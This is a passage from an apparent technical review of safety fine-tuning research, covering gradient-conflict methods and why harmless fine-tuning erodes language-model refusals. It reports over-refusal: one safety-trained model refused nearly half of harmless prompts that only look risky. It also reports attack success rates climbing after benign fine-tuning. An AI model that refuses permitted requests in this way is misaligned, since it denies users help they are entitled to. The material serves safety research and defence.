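| Qwen, original | 44.8 | 16.0 | 3.33 | 73.5 | 64.3 |
| SFT | 90.5 → 87.4 | 64.2 → 57.6 | 0.79 → 3.61 | 72.0 → 73.2 | 57.3 → 63.0 |
| DPO | 63.6 → 72.6 | 41.4 → 49.4 | 1.57 → 3.35 | 73.4 → 72.8 | 63.2 → 63.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 95.5 → 97.1 | 65.8 → 63.6 | 0.53 → 3.03 | 72.1 → 70.6 | 51.9 → 64.0 |
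| Llama, original | 56.6 | 15.8 | 1.90 | 71.1 | 67.3 |
| SFT | 97.3 → 94.8 | 50.0 → 47.0 | 0.72 → 2.88 | 70.0 → 70.9 | 57.1 → 60.3 |
| DPO | 97.7 → 85.9 | 42.8 → 38.4 | 0.25 → 3.05 | 66.2 → 71.6 | 41.2 → 63.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 99.9 → 94.5 | 59.4 → 45.8 | 0.28 → 3.28 | 69.0 → 70.0 | 43.3 → 57.7 |

OGPSA improved IFEval in every case, often by a lot. On Llama, it also lowered both of these safety scores in every case, so some of the recovered ability may come from weaker safety training. With DPO on Qwen, both safety and most measures of ability improved.

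The headline result is less convincing. In the two-stage training, OGPSA raised the "average gain" over the original model from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama. This figure averages the relative changes on ten benchmarks, so a change from 0.5% to 3% on SimpleQA has a large effect on it. On Qwen, SimpleQA accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points gained. On Llama, it contributes 15.8 points, more than the total gain of 13.2, and without SimpleQA OGPSA would rank below plain training. The results also have no error bars.

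OGPSA did better overall than three common remedies. Mixing in 10,000 general examples usually preserved SimpleQA performance but weakened safety. Averaging the old and new parameters had a similar drawback, while LoRA often kept safety high but lost more ability. OGPSA also took less time than mixing in general data. SFT took 1 hour 49 minutes alone, 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA and 4 hours 5 minutes with the general data.

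### Which gradients to protect, and when

Sun and colleagues argue that the reference sets should match the abilities a developer wants to keep. With DPO on Qwen, protecting only the HaluEval direction raised the SimpleQA score from 1.57% to 3.17%, compared with 1.94% for the UltraFeedback direction alone. But when they used 200 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K as the only reference set during SFT, the score rose from 0.79% to 3.44%, almost as much as with the original two sets. That result doesn't fit their argument, because maths problems contain few of the facts tested in SimpleQA. Perhaps using either GSM8K or HaluEval as a reference set preserves a general habit of answering direct questions.

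The timing of the measurement also mattered. When the researchers computed the protected directions only once, at the start, SimpleQA was 1.02% after SFT and 1.50% after DPO, about the same as with no projection. MMLU held up well without refreshing, so the fixed directions still helped preserve at least some abilities. But measuring a gradient only before training can miss interference that develops as the parameters change.

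The experiments don't show that gradient conflict caused the loss of general ability. Sun and colleagues report no dot products or cosines between the safety and reference gradients, so we can't tell whether models lost more ability in runs with more conflict. They leave conflict diagnostics to future work.

### A map of conflict by attention head

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, measured conflict in attention heads before training, then checked the results. Attention heads are the units in each layer that determine which earlier tokens the model uses. The paper's method, Conflict-Aware Sparse Tuning (CAST), scores each head using two metrics and trains only the low-scoring heads.

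The first metric, optimization conflict, compares the safety and general gradients for the head's own parameters:

$$O(h) = \frac{1 - \cos\big(g_s(h),\, g_r(h)\big)}{2}.$$

The interference score is 0 when the gradients point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles and 1 when they point in opposite directions. The safety gradient comes from 500 harmful prompts and the general gradient from 500 MMLU questions.

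The second metric, functional sensitivity, measures how much the model relies on the head. Cai and colleagues switch off one head at a time and record the change in MMLU accuracy and in the refusal rate on harmful prompts, ignoring the direction of the change. They convert both to percentile ranks between 0 and 1 and define

$$S(h) = e^{\,R_{\text{general}}(h) - R_{\text{safety}}(h)}, \qquad C(h) = O(h)\,S(h).$$

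A head whose gradients have a cosine of $-0.6$ has $O = 0.8$. If its ranks are 0.9 for general ability and 0.2 for safety, $S$ is about 2.0 and the conflict score $C$ is 1.6. Swapping the ranks lowers $C$ to 0.4, although the gradients are just as opposed.

The published averages don't fit this definition. When Cai and colleagues sorted Llama's heads into quarters by $S$, the quarters averaged 2.38, 1.86, 1.45 and 1.13. The differences between two sets of percentile ranks should average about zero, so the lowest quarter should average well below 1. The general rank alone would give about 2.41, 1.87, 1.46 and 1.14, so the safety ranks may have played no part in the actual scores.

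### Training the same number of heads

Cai and colleagues divided the heads into four equal groups by conflict score and trained one group at a time, with the same settings and the same 10,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, half harmful and half harmless. They used LoRA to train only the matrices that produce each head's queries, and averaged the results of three runs. The table shows average ability on four benchmarks (MMLU, commonsense questions and two maths tests), followed by average resistance to harmful requests on three benchmarks.

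| Heads trained | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
| Random 25% | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| Highest-conflict 25% | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
| Lowest-conflict 25% | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |

Training the high-conflict heads lowered general ability more than training the low-conflict heads did on all three models. On Llama, ability fell by 10.1 points with the high-conflict heads and 4.8 with the low-conflict heads, at nearly equal safety. On Qwen, training the low-conflict heads gave better results for both safety and ability. On Mistral, training the high-conflict heads raised the safety score 5 points above that of the low-conflict heads, but ability fell by more than 16 points, compared with 3 for the low-conflict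 heads.

Using the map to choose low-conflict heads, instead of choosing heads at random, saved between 1.7 and 3.5 points of ability. On Llama, training a random quarter of the heads instead of all of them saved 21 points, so most of the improvement over full training there came from training fewer heads.

The large gap on Qwen also may not mean that accuracy falls gradually as conflict increases. From the highest-conflict group to the lowest, accuracy on GSM8K was 36.2%, 30.0%, 29.9% and 83.8%. The third group had much less conflict than the first but did slightly worse. In examples from models that did badly, the model gave an answer without showing its working. If a model stops showing its working, its accuracy could drop suddenly, largely regardless of how much mathematical ability it has lost.

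### Did conflict predict the tax?

Of these three methods, CAST is the only one whose developers tested prediction. For each group of heads, they compared the average score before training with the ability lost per point of safety gained. The correlation was 0.95 on Llama, 0.73 on Qwen and 0.95 on Mistral. The agreement across three models is encouraging, but each correlation has only four data points, so it must exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

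Gradient conflict alone had correlations of 0.96, 0.62 and 0.77. It was unreliable at finding the worst heads. On Qwen the third of the four groups had the highest cost, and on Mistral the second did. But it found cheap heads about as well as the combined score:

| Lowest quarter chosen by | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient conflict alone | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Sensitivity alone | 0.22 | 1.02 | 0.19 |
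| Combined score | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The numbers are points of ability lost per point of safety gained, so lower is better. Cai and colleagues argue that both metrics are necessary. The combined score was more consistent for ranking all the groups, but the cosine was enough for deciding which heads to train. The conflicts were also mild, with an average cosine of about $-0.26$ on Llama and $-0.14$ on Qwen in the quarter of heads with the most opposed gradients.

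The forecast depended on the retain sample. When the researchers built the map from 100 GSM8K problems instead of MMLU questions, the lowest-conflict group was no longer the best. On Llama it averaged 54.7 for general ability, compared with 62.1 for the group above it, so a developer who used this map to choose heads would have trained the wrong ones. Cai and colleagues attribute the failure to the sensitivity metric, which underrates heads that matter for reasoning because a model can often solve a maths problem with any one head switched off.

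High scores clustered in the middle layers, whereas Wang and colleagues found that gradient ascent mainly damaged the shallow layers. CAST also leaves out most of a model's parameters, including the feed-forward layers that help store facts.

Combining head selection with projection can improve ability more than projection alone. When Cai and colleagues applied PCGrad to all of Llama's heads, ability rose from 36.8 to 59.7 and safety hardly changed. Training only the low-conflict heads with PCGrad raised ability further, to 64.8. On Qwen, PCGrad raised ability from 49.9 to 74.1 but lowered safety from 88.7 to 77.0. Some of the benefit may come from the general data that PCGrad uses, which were MMLU questions. Mistral's MMLU score rose to 53.1%, above the original 47.0%.

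### A tax at every step in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and safety training can disrupt it. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from OGPSA's, uses reinforcement learning to train such models on safety and reasoning tasks together. It defines the overall tax as the drop in reasoning performance from the original model, and counts any improvement as zero.

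They also define a tax for each step. Starting from the same parameters, they compare an update that uses only the reasoning gradient with one that also uses the safety gradient. The per-step safety tax is the difference in reasoning performance after the two updates:

$$\Delta_t^{\text{tax}} \approx -h\,(g_s \cdot g_r).$$

The per-step tax uses the first-order estimate from the start of the report, but it compares the joint update with the reasoning update alone. Let the safety gradient be $g_s = (-3, 4)$, the reasoning gradient $g_r = (1, 0)$ and the step size $h = 0.1$, and give the reasoning gradient a weight of 4. The reasoning update alone lowers the reasoning loss by 0.4, and the joint update lowers it by 0.1. The per-step tax is therefore 0.3, even though the joint update improves the model's reasoning.

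If the safety and reasoning gradients conflict, SAVeR² applies the same one-sided projection to the safety gradient as GRU does to the forgetting gradient. According to the main text, it then adds the reasoning gradient. But the appendix pseudocode omits the reasoning gradient from the final update, so that version would keep reasoning performance unchanged to first order instead of improving it.

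The projection has a price, which Sun and colleagues state openly: "severe gradient conflicts can heavily truncate the safety gradient". They measure this with a conflict ratio $\gamma$. They split the reasoning gradient into a part along the safety gradient, $g_r^{\parallel}$, and a part at right angles to it, $g_r^{\perp}$. When the gradients conflict,

$$\|\tilde g_s\|^2 = \frac{\|g_s\|^2}{1 + \gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\|g_r^{\parallel}\|^2}{\|g_r^{\perp}\|^2} = \frac{\cos^2(g_s, g_r)}{1 - \cos^2(g_s, g_r)}.$$

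A fraction $1/(1+\gamma)$ of the first-order progress on safety remains, the same fraction as with PCGrad's projection. The ratio $\gamma$ is 0.56 at a cosine of $-0.6$ and 4.3 at $-0.9$.

### Leaving out the reasoning examples that conflict

To keep more of the safety gradient, SAVeR² estimates how strongly each reasoning example conflicts with the safety update and computes $g_r$ only from the examples with the least conflict. This reduces $\gamma$, but it also removes protection from the examples most at risk from the safety update.

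Suppose two reasoning examples have gradients $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and $g_s$ is again $(-3, 4)$. Their dot products with $g_s$ are $+1$ and $-7$. If the method keeps only the first example, it detects no conflict and leaves the safety gradient unchanged. A descent step with learning rate 0.1 then raises the loss on the second example by 0.7 and the average loss by 0.3.

This gap affects the paper's guarantee. Sun and colleagues prove that the total tax cannot exceed a sum of curvature terms proportional to the squared step sizes, but the proof assumes that $g_r$ is the gradient of the whole reasoning objective. The method uses a noisy gradient from a batch chosen to exclude the worst conflicts, so first-order damage can still occur.

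The experiments used distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the full 671-billion-parameter model. Training started with 100 safety examples, followed by reinforcement learning on harmful prompts and on maths, code and general reasoning tasks. GPT-4o graded the safety of both the reasoning and the answers. Baselines included STAR-1, which fine-tunes on safety reasoning, and GRPO, the same kind of reinforcement learning with a single safety reward.

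| Method, 7B model | Safety average | General average | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.0 | 65.5 | 92.8 | 39.8 |
| STAR-1 | 82.8 | 61.5 | 90.4 | 36.1 |
| GRPO | 78.7 | 61.8 | 91.8 | 34.9 |
| SAVeR² | 92.8 | 64.8 | 93.1 | 33.7 |

SAVeR² was by far the safest of these, and its general average fell by only 0.7 points because small gains on other tests largely offset a 6-point drop on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The 14B model's average rose by half a point, but its MMLU score fell by 3 points. Sun and colleagues' claim to have effectively eliminated the tax is therefore too strong.

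An ablation suggests that the projection explains only part of the result. Without the reasoning-preserving mechanism, the 7B model scored 90.6% on MATH-500 and 32.5% on LiveCodeBench. Adding the mechanism restored about 2.5 points in maths but only 1.2 in programming, or two of the 166 problems. Safety also improved, which is hard to attribute to a step that removes part of the safety gradient. As with OGPSA, Sun and colleagues used conflict to guide training but didn't test whether it predicted the loss of ability.

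### Refusals of harmless requests

A safety-trained model can keep its abilities and still refuse to use them. For example, it may decline to explain how to kill a computer process because the wording resembles a dangerous request. Most general benchmarks contain few harmless questions that sound dangerous, so they can miss this side effect.

Only the SAVeR² experiments properly measured how often a model refuses harmless prompts. Sun, Liu and colleagues tested the 7B model on three sets of harmless prompts that look risky and counted its refusals. They also tested a version trained with additional harmless prompts and rewards for answering them.

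| 7B model | Harmless prompts refused | Safety average |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.7% | 51.7 |
| SAVeR² | 47.7% | 99.0 |
| SAVeR² with harmless training prompts | 22.3% | 96.1 |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3 |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3 |

The safety average here covers only two benchmarks, so it differs from the one in the previous table. Its values for SAVeR² without the extra prompts match the results in the paper's main safety table. The version with a general average of 64.8, barely below the original model's, therefore seems to be the one that refused almost half of these prompts. The prompts are deliberately difficult, so the refusal rate in ordinary use would probably be much lower. But a tenfold rise in refusals is a large side effect that the general average doesn't show. The paper gives no general-ability scores for the version with the extra prompts.

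The other two studies provide much less information. Sun, Zhang and colleagues evaluated OGPSA on XSTest, a benchmark made to detect exaggerated refusals, but they ran only its unsafe prompts, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. Refusals earn no credit on SimpleQA or IFEval, so they could explain some of the fall in those scores, but the scores don't separate refusals from wrong answers. In the CAST study, half the training prompts were harmless, which should discourage needless refusals. Cai and colleagues show one example of a needless refusal, in which a fully trained model declined to work out a babysitter's pay, but they don't report how often this happened.

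A gradient test can miss these refusals for the same reason a benchmark can. The reasoning data in SAVeR² consisted of maths, code and similar tasks, so the projection had no examples of harmless requests that look dangerous. A developer could compute a separate retain gradient on such requests, but it would probably conflict strongly with the safety gradient, because the model has to answer one set of requests and refuse another with similar wording. A strict projection would then remove much of the safety update. Training on both sets, as Sun, Liu and colleagues did, at least lets the model learn to tell them apart.

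## When harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's safety. When a customer trains a released model to solve maths problems or write database queries, for example, the model can lose much of its tendency to refuse harmful requests, even if the training data contain nothing harmful. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. The success rate of attacks on the model rose from 6.2% to 75.4%.

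When harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals, the alignment tax runs in reverse. The update now follows the user-task gradient $g_u$, and the safety gradient $g_s$ represents what the model should keep. As before, the gradients conflict when their dot product is negative, and a small step then raises the safety loss.

If conflict between these gradients explains the lost refusals, removing the conflict should preserve refusals, and data with little conflict should be safe to train on. Research from 2024 linked gradient features of harmless examples to the loss of safety after training, which made this explanation plausible.

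### Projecting the user's update

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a defence for companies that fine-tune models on data uploaded by customers. It computes a safety gradient on 100 harmful prompts, penalising KL divergence from the original model instead of training on fixed refusals. If this gradient conflicts with the user-task gradient, SafeGrad projects the user-task gradient with the same one-sided rule as GRU. It also adds the safety gradient at every step, with a default weight of 1. As in GU, the safety gradient is zero at first, so conflict can only appear once the model has begun to change.

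In tests of SafeGrad, Gemma-3-4B was fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences, using 1,000 examples of which 5% to 25% were harmful. Averaged over five proportions of harmful examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 49.4% of harmful prompts after plain fine-tuning and 4.0% after fine-tuning with SafeGrad. SafeGrad lowered accuracy on the task from 94.3% to 93.7%. When the task was GSM8K maths problems, it reduced unsafe answers from 33.2% to 3.8% and raised accuracy from 60.0% to 66.2%.

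It is hard to tell how much of this protection comes from the projection, because the main experiments don't include a version with the KL loss and no projection. Projection amounts to extra weight on $g_s$, which SafeGrad already includes with a weight of 1. With 25% harmful data, the cosine between the two gradients was only $-0.05$, so if both had the same length, projection would add only 0.05 to that weight. The user-task gradient would have to be 20 times as long as $g_s$ for projection to add 1. That could happen, because the KL gradient is short while the model is still close to the original.

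The choice of safety loss clearly mattered. With ten safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 4.6% of harmful prompts when trained with the KL loss and 31.5% when trained with the ordinary loss on refusals. There is also some indirect evidence that the projection helped. With 20% harmful data, projection with the ordinary refusal loss left 11.7% unsafe answers, compared with 32.7% for a baseline that mixed refusals into the user's data. However, the baseline also gave the refusals less weight, because it mixed 100 of them into 1,000 other examples, and this may explain part of the difference.

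SafeGrad gives even less reason to think that gradient conflict explains the damage from harmless data. When Yi and colleagues removed all harmful examples, the cosine was 0.02, which they describe as no conflict. The conflict they found came from the harmful examples and grew with their proportion in the data.

### Estimating the safety gradient from one example

In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026; not the Zhang and colleagues who proposed NPO) found conflict between task and safety gradients on harmless data. As Llama-3.1-8B learned maths or code, the cosine between the two gradients fluctuated around zero but was mostly negative.

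Their method, Safety-Preserving Fine-tuning (SPF), computes the safety gradient from a single example, a question about bypassing safety checks paired with a refusal. They justify this by comparing the main directions of the gradient from one example with those from a full batch. The overlap was above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. One reason may be that many refusals begin with nearly the same words, so examples about different kinds of harm can produce similar gradients.

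At each step, SPF works as follows:

1. It computes the user-task gradient on a batch of 64 examples and the safety gradient on the single refusal.
2. If their dot product is zero or positive, it uses the user-task gradient unchanged.
3. If they conflict, it arranges both gradients as matrices with the same shapes as the model's weights. It then finds the few main directions of each safety matrix, usually about ten, through singular value decomposition.
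4. It removes those directions from the user-task gradient:

$$\tilde G_u = G_u - UU^\top G_u,$$

where the columns of $U$ are the safety directions.

This removes more than the conflict. Suppose that for one weight matrix,

$$G_s = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_u = \begin{pmatrix} -3 & 4 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Their dot product is $-3$. SafeGrad's projection would remove only the $-3$ and keep 70% of the first-order progress on the task. The only direction in $U$ is $(1, 0)$, so SPF removes the whole top row, including the harmless 4, and keeps 17%. SPF removes a much smaller share of the task gradient in a real model, where ten directions are few compared with the thousands of rows in a weight matrix. If the safety directions were randomly oriented, removing ten from a matrix with 4,096 rows would keep 99.8% of the gradient's squared length on average. The paper's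 convergence proof assumes this randomness, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that the gradients tend to oppose each other.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues tested three models on maths problems and on writing SQL database queries. The table gives attack success rates and task scores in percent.

| Model and task | Original attack success | After plain fine-tuning | After SPF | Task score, plain → SPF |
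|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 1.5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 84.9 → 84.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 1.5 | 28.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 → 98.0 |
| Mistral-7B, maths | 23.6 | 29.4 | 1.8 | 51.5 → 51.5 |
| Mistral-7B, code | 23.6 | 34.5 | 4.2 | 85.6 → 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 12.1 | 14.5 | 0.3 | 80.9 → 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 12.1 | 21.8 | 1.5 | 99.3 → 99.2 |

The paper gives Qwen's figure after code training as 21.8% in one place and 27.0% in another, but both are far above SPF's 1.5%. SPF protected refusals in all six cases with almost no loss in task performance. In one comparison, it took 1.61 GPU hours, only 0.35 more than plain fine-tuning.

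SPF even made the models safer than they were before fine-tuning, although it never adds the safety gradient to the update. The researchers' explanation is that SPF leaves steps alone when the gradients agree and neutralises the others, so small improvements in safety can accumulate. Their results on harmful training data fit this explanation. Gradients from such data strongly oppose the safety gradient, so few steps should improve safety, and attack success stayed close to its original level on all three models. Another possibility is that the models also became more likely to refuse harmless requests. The evaluation covers task scores, general knowledge and resistance to jailbreaks, but it doesn't directly measure needless refusals.

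SPF's guarantee depends on curvature. Zhang and colleagues prove that one projected step raises the safety loss by at most

$$\frac{C h^2}{2}\,\|\tilde g_u\|^2,$$

where $C$ is an upper limit on the curvature of the safety loss and $\tilde g_u$ is the projected gradient. The proof assumes that the step is exactly orthogonal to the safety gradient. In practice, SPF estimates that gradient from one example and removes only its main directions, so some first-order damage can remain.

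### How often do the gradients conflict?

*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) also observed gradient conflict on harmless data. The method identifies neurons that respond strongly to harmful requests, switches them off during training and teaches the model to refuse without them. This is meant to spread safety over more neurons, so that an attacker can't remove it by disabling a few. While Llama-3.1-8B learned sentiment classification, the task and safety gradients conflicted "in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps". At those steps, NeuronGuard chose one of the two gradients at random and projected it against the other.

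Yi and colleagues had found a cosine of 0.02 on the same sentiment dataset. The results are compatible if that figure is an average, since an average near zero can include many steps with a negative cosine. The two studies also used different models and safety losses. Part of NeuronGuard's loss trains the model to refuse with important neurons switched off, which is harder than preserving refusals it already gives. The conflict that Gao and colleagues saw may partly come from this harder requirement, so we can't infer from it how often ordinary fine-tuning would erode existing refusals.

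### Testing data with little conflict

Guo and colleagues tested whether harmless data with little conflict would leave refusals intact. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each in its original form and in two versions with extra safety training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. Both extra-trained versions refused every harmful request in HEx-PHI, the benchmark for measuring attack success. They then trained all the parameters of each version on harmless examples from Alpaca or from Dolly, another instruction dataset, and averaged the results of two runs.

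After fine-tuning on 100 examples, attack success was between 59.6% and 85.7% in all twelve combinations, and highest for Llama with 256 safety examples, fine-tuned on Alpaca. A version of Llama that had learned to refuse through DPO did no better, with attack success rising from 0% to 67.0%. Extra safety training made the models refuse more before fine-tuning but gave them little protection afterwards.

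To test the role of conflict, the researchers ranked Alpaca examples with two existing gradient-based methods and trained Llama on 100 low-conflict examples from each ranking. The table compares attack success rates after this training with those after training on 100 random examples.

| Llama version | Random | Low conflict, method 1 | Low conflict, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
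| 256 safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Guo and colleagues write that high-conflict, low-conflict and random subsets all damaged safety to a comparable degree. Their results table has no figures for the high-conflict subsets, and "comparable" is too strong for the other two. Low-conflict data gave lower attack success than random data in five of the six comparisons, by 9 to 29 points. Variation between runs probably doesn't explain most of these gaps, because the random-subset scores differ by only up to 4 points from the scores for 100 Alpaca examples in the main experiment. Elsewhere they write that conflict affects how severe the damage is but isn't necessary for it, which fits the results better.

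This is strong evidence against using either ranking to pick safe training data. Even after fine-tuning on the best low-conflict subset, the model answered more than half of the harmful requests. This result also counts against the idea that a few unusually conflicting examples cause the damage, since the damage was severe without them.

The result is weaker evidence about conflict during training. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, the safety loss can only rise if the dot product of the two gradients is negative at one or more steps. If the safety loss rises, the gradients therefore probably conflicted at some point, unless the steps were large or the optimizer changed their direction. The rankings used gradients from before training, and Guo and colleagues didn't track the dot product as the model changed. Examples that conflict little with safety at first may conflict with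 it later, and curvature can cause that change. Their experiment shows that conflict measured before training isn't necessary for the damage, but it doesn't rule out conflict during training.

The experiment also doesn't show that projection fails as a defence, because Guo and colleagues didn't test it. Methods such as SPF recompute the safety gradient at every step, so they can respond to conflict missed by a ranking made before training. SPF's results on maths and code are encouraging, but plain fine-tuning did much less damage there, raising Llama's attack success rate to at most 28.5% after five passes through the data. A more demanding test would use SPF while fine-tuning on the same random and low-conflict Alpaca subsets, and record the dot products at every step. Even if SPF preserved refusals there, conflict might not be the whole explanation, because SPF removes more of the update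 than the conflicting part.

### The output-routing explanation

Guo and colleagues propose that the model still detects harmful requests after fine-tuning, but that this detection no longer triggers a refusal. On this view, safety training mostly teaches the model to link its internal representation of harm to a refusal, and much of that link is in the last layers. Small changes near the output can then undo refusals without removing that representation.

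Their first evidence comes from the Fisher information matrix. They estimate it separately for each weight matrix as

$$\hat F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,g_i^\top,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the correct answer on example $i$. They call the largest eigenvalue the sharpness. It measures how sensitive the answers are in the most sensitive direction. They computed it on 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals, and on 100 questions from SciQ, a science exam.

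Before extra safety training, the largest eigenvalue made up 49.1% of the sum of the top 64 on safety and 27.1% on SciQ. In the second-to-last layer, the figures were 71.8% and 22.3%. This is consistent with Zhang, Ma and colleagues' finding that safety gradients are low-dimensional, although similar wording in the refusals could partly explain both results. Safety training then reduced sharpness roughly a hundredfold in most layers. After 100 harmless examples, sharpness on safety rose 11.2-fold in the final layer's output projection, the matrix that writes the feed-forward network's result back into the model's running state, but kept falling in the middle layers. For a model trained on SciQ, the corresponding sharpness on science questions rose only 1.2-fold.

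The loss of refusals could have caused the rise in sharpness, rather than the reverse. If the probability of a refusal token falls from 0.99 to just under 0.97, the slope of its log-probability in its own logit, $1 - p$, more than triples, and the square of that slope grows about elevenfold. The matrix contains products of gradients, so a modest loss of confidence in refusals could raise sharpness by the observed amount. But that loss can't easily explain why sharpness rose near the output and fell in the middle layers, so where sharpness changed is better evidence for routing than how much it changed.

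The researchers also read out the model's intermediate states as if they were final predictions. After fine-tuning, the signal for words that begin a refusal still grew through the layers, but the signal for words that begin a compliant answer rose earlier and ended higher. This supports the claim that the model hadn't simply lost its refusal signal.

They then used activation patching, which means copying an internal state from one model into another to see how the output changes. For each harmful prompt, they copied the state at the first word of the answer from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time, and measured the gap between the scores of refusal words and compliance words. Later layers had a larger effect, and copying the final layer's state restored 96.9% of the safe model's gap. Copying in the other direction made the safe model favour compliance.

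This test can hardly show that the final layer controls the switch, though Guo and colleagues take it as causal evidence that it does. Only a normalisation and the output matrix come after the final layer's state, so copying that state transfers almost the whole prediction for the next word, wherever in the model the difference arose. Copying it would restore the refusal even if an early layer had caused all the damage. Replacing the weights of one layer at a time would be a better test.

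### Recovering the refusals

The recovery experiments are easier to interpret. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to return attack success to 0% in both model families. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 were enough. Guo and colleagues also made the fine-tuned Llama begin every answer with a short apology, without changing any parameters. Attack success fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000. An apology doesn't indicate which requests are harmful, so the model must still have had some ability to continue with a refusal.

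Recovery doesn't prove that the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones survived, because a model that refused everything would also have an attack success rate of 0%. The researchers tested general ability after recovery with multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, which may not reveal needless refusals. Most scores changed little or improved, but accuracy on BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, fell by 10.6 points in one Llama version and 13.0 in one Qwen version. Another useful check would be to count how many safety examples a model without any earlier safety training needs to reach 0%. If ten were also enough for that model, quick recovery would be little evidence of what fine-tuning had left intact.

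The amount of change to the model may matter as much as its direction. Training all of the original Llama's parameters on 100 Alpaca examples lowered MMLU from 68.6% to 55.0%, so the damage wasn't limited to refusals. Training with LoRA on 100 examples left MMLU at 68.2% and attack success at only 2.4%. With 5,000 examples, LoRA's attack success rose to 44.8%. Guo and colleagues attribute LoRA's protection to lower sharpness near the output, but they don't report the sharpness of the LoRA models. ASAM, a training method that seeks flatter regions of the loss, was much less effective than LoRA on the original Llama, with 63.3% attack success after 100 examples. It worked better on the original Qwen, where attack success was 32.7%, compared with 63.6% for ordinary training.

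If the routing explanation is right, it could help explain why SPF works, because refusals that depend on a few directions are easier to protect than an ability spread over thousands. In SPF's tests on a mixture of maths and harmful examples, protecting about ten directions was enough to bring attack success close to zero, while protecting 100 or more noticeably lowered maths accuracy.

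## When curvature makes a harmless gradient harmful

Fine-tuning on low-conflict examples still broke refusals in Guo and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because conflict developed during training. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe how this could happen: the first fine-tuning steps may leave refusals unaffected, but the curvature of the task loss then steers later updates towards the parameters that refusals depend on.

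### A safety gradient near zero

If safety training has brought a model to a minimum of the safety loss, the safety gradient is zero. Its dot product with any task gradient is therefore zero, and the cosine is undefined. Springer and colleagues assume that the model starts exactly at such a minimum, and relax the assumption slightly in an appendix. A real model is probably only close to a minimum, where the safety gradient is small and an estimate of it from a few examples may be mostly noise.

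A model with two parameters, $x$ and $y$, shows the problem. Let the losses be

$$L_{\text{task}} = -x + 0.2\,xy, \qquad L_{\text{safety}} = 50\,y^2.$$

At the origin, the task gradient is $(-1, 0)$ and the safety gradient is $(0, 0)$. The first step raises $x$ and leaves $y$ unchanged, so it does no damage.

Close to the minimum, a tiny change in the parameters can also flip the sign of the cosine. At $x = 1$ the task gradient is about $(-1, 0.2)$. Its cosine with the safety gradient is $+0.2$ if $y = 0.001$ and $-0.2$ if $y = -0.001$, although the safety loss is 0.00005 in both cases.

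Near the minimum, damage depends on curvature instead. A small move $\delta$ raises the safety loss by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta,$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix for the safety data. In the example, the only non-zero entry of $F$ is 100, for $y$. Changing $x$ costs nothing, while changing $y$ by 0.1 costs 0.5. The Fisher matrix can reveal such a direction even when the average gradient is zero, because it averages products of the gradients for single answers. Two answers with gradients $(0, 10)$ and $(0, -10)$ average to zero, but the squares of their second entries average to 100.

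Fine-tuning on an unrelated, harmless task can break refusals even if only a few directions are sensitive. Springer and colleagues prove that a random update in $n$ dimensions has only about $d/n$ of its squared length in any fixed set of $d$ directions. For 10 directions in a model with a billion parameters, that is one part in 100 million. Refusals break far too often for this estimate to describe real fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues give two reasons: real updates aren't random, and the gradient and the sensitive directions both change as the parameters change.

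### From the first step to the fourth power

To follow the path, Springer and colleagues replace separate training steps with gradient flow, a smooth path along which the parameters always move against the current gradient. The time $t$ corresponds to the sum of the step sizes. Let $g_u$ be the task gradient at the start and $H_u$ the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss. After a short time the parameters have moved by about $-t\,g_u$, which changes the gradient to about $g_u - t\,H_u g_u$. Adding up the movement gives

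$$\theta(t) - \theta^* \approx -t\,g_u + \frac{t^2}{2}\,H_u\,g_u,$$

where $\theta^*$ is the starting model.

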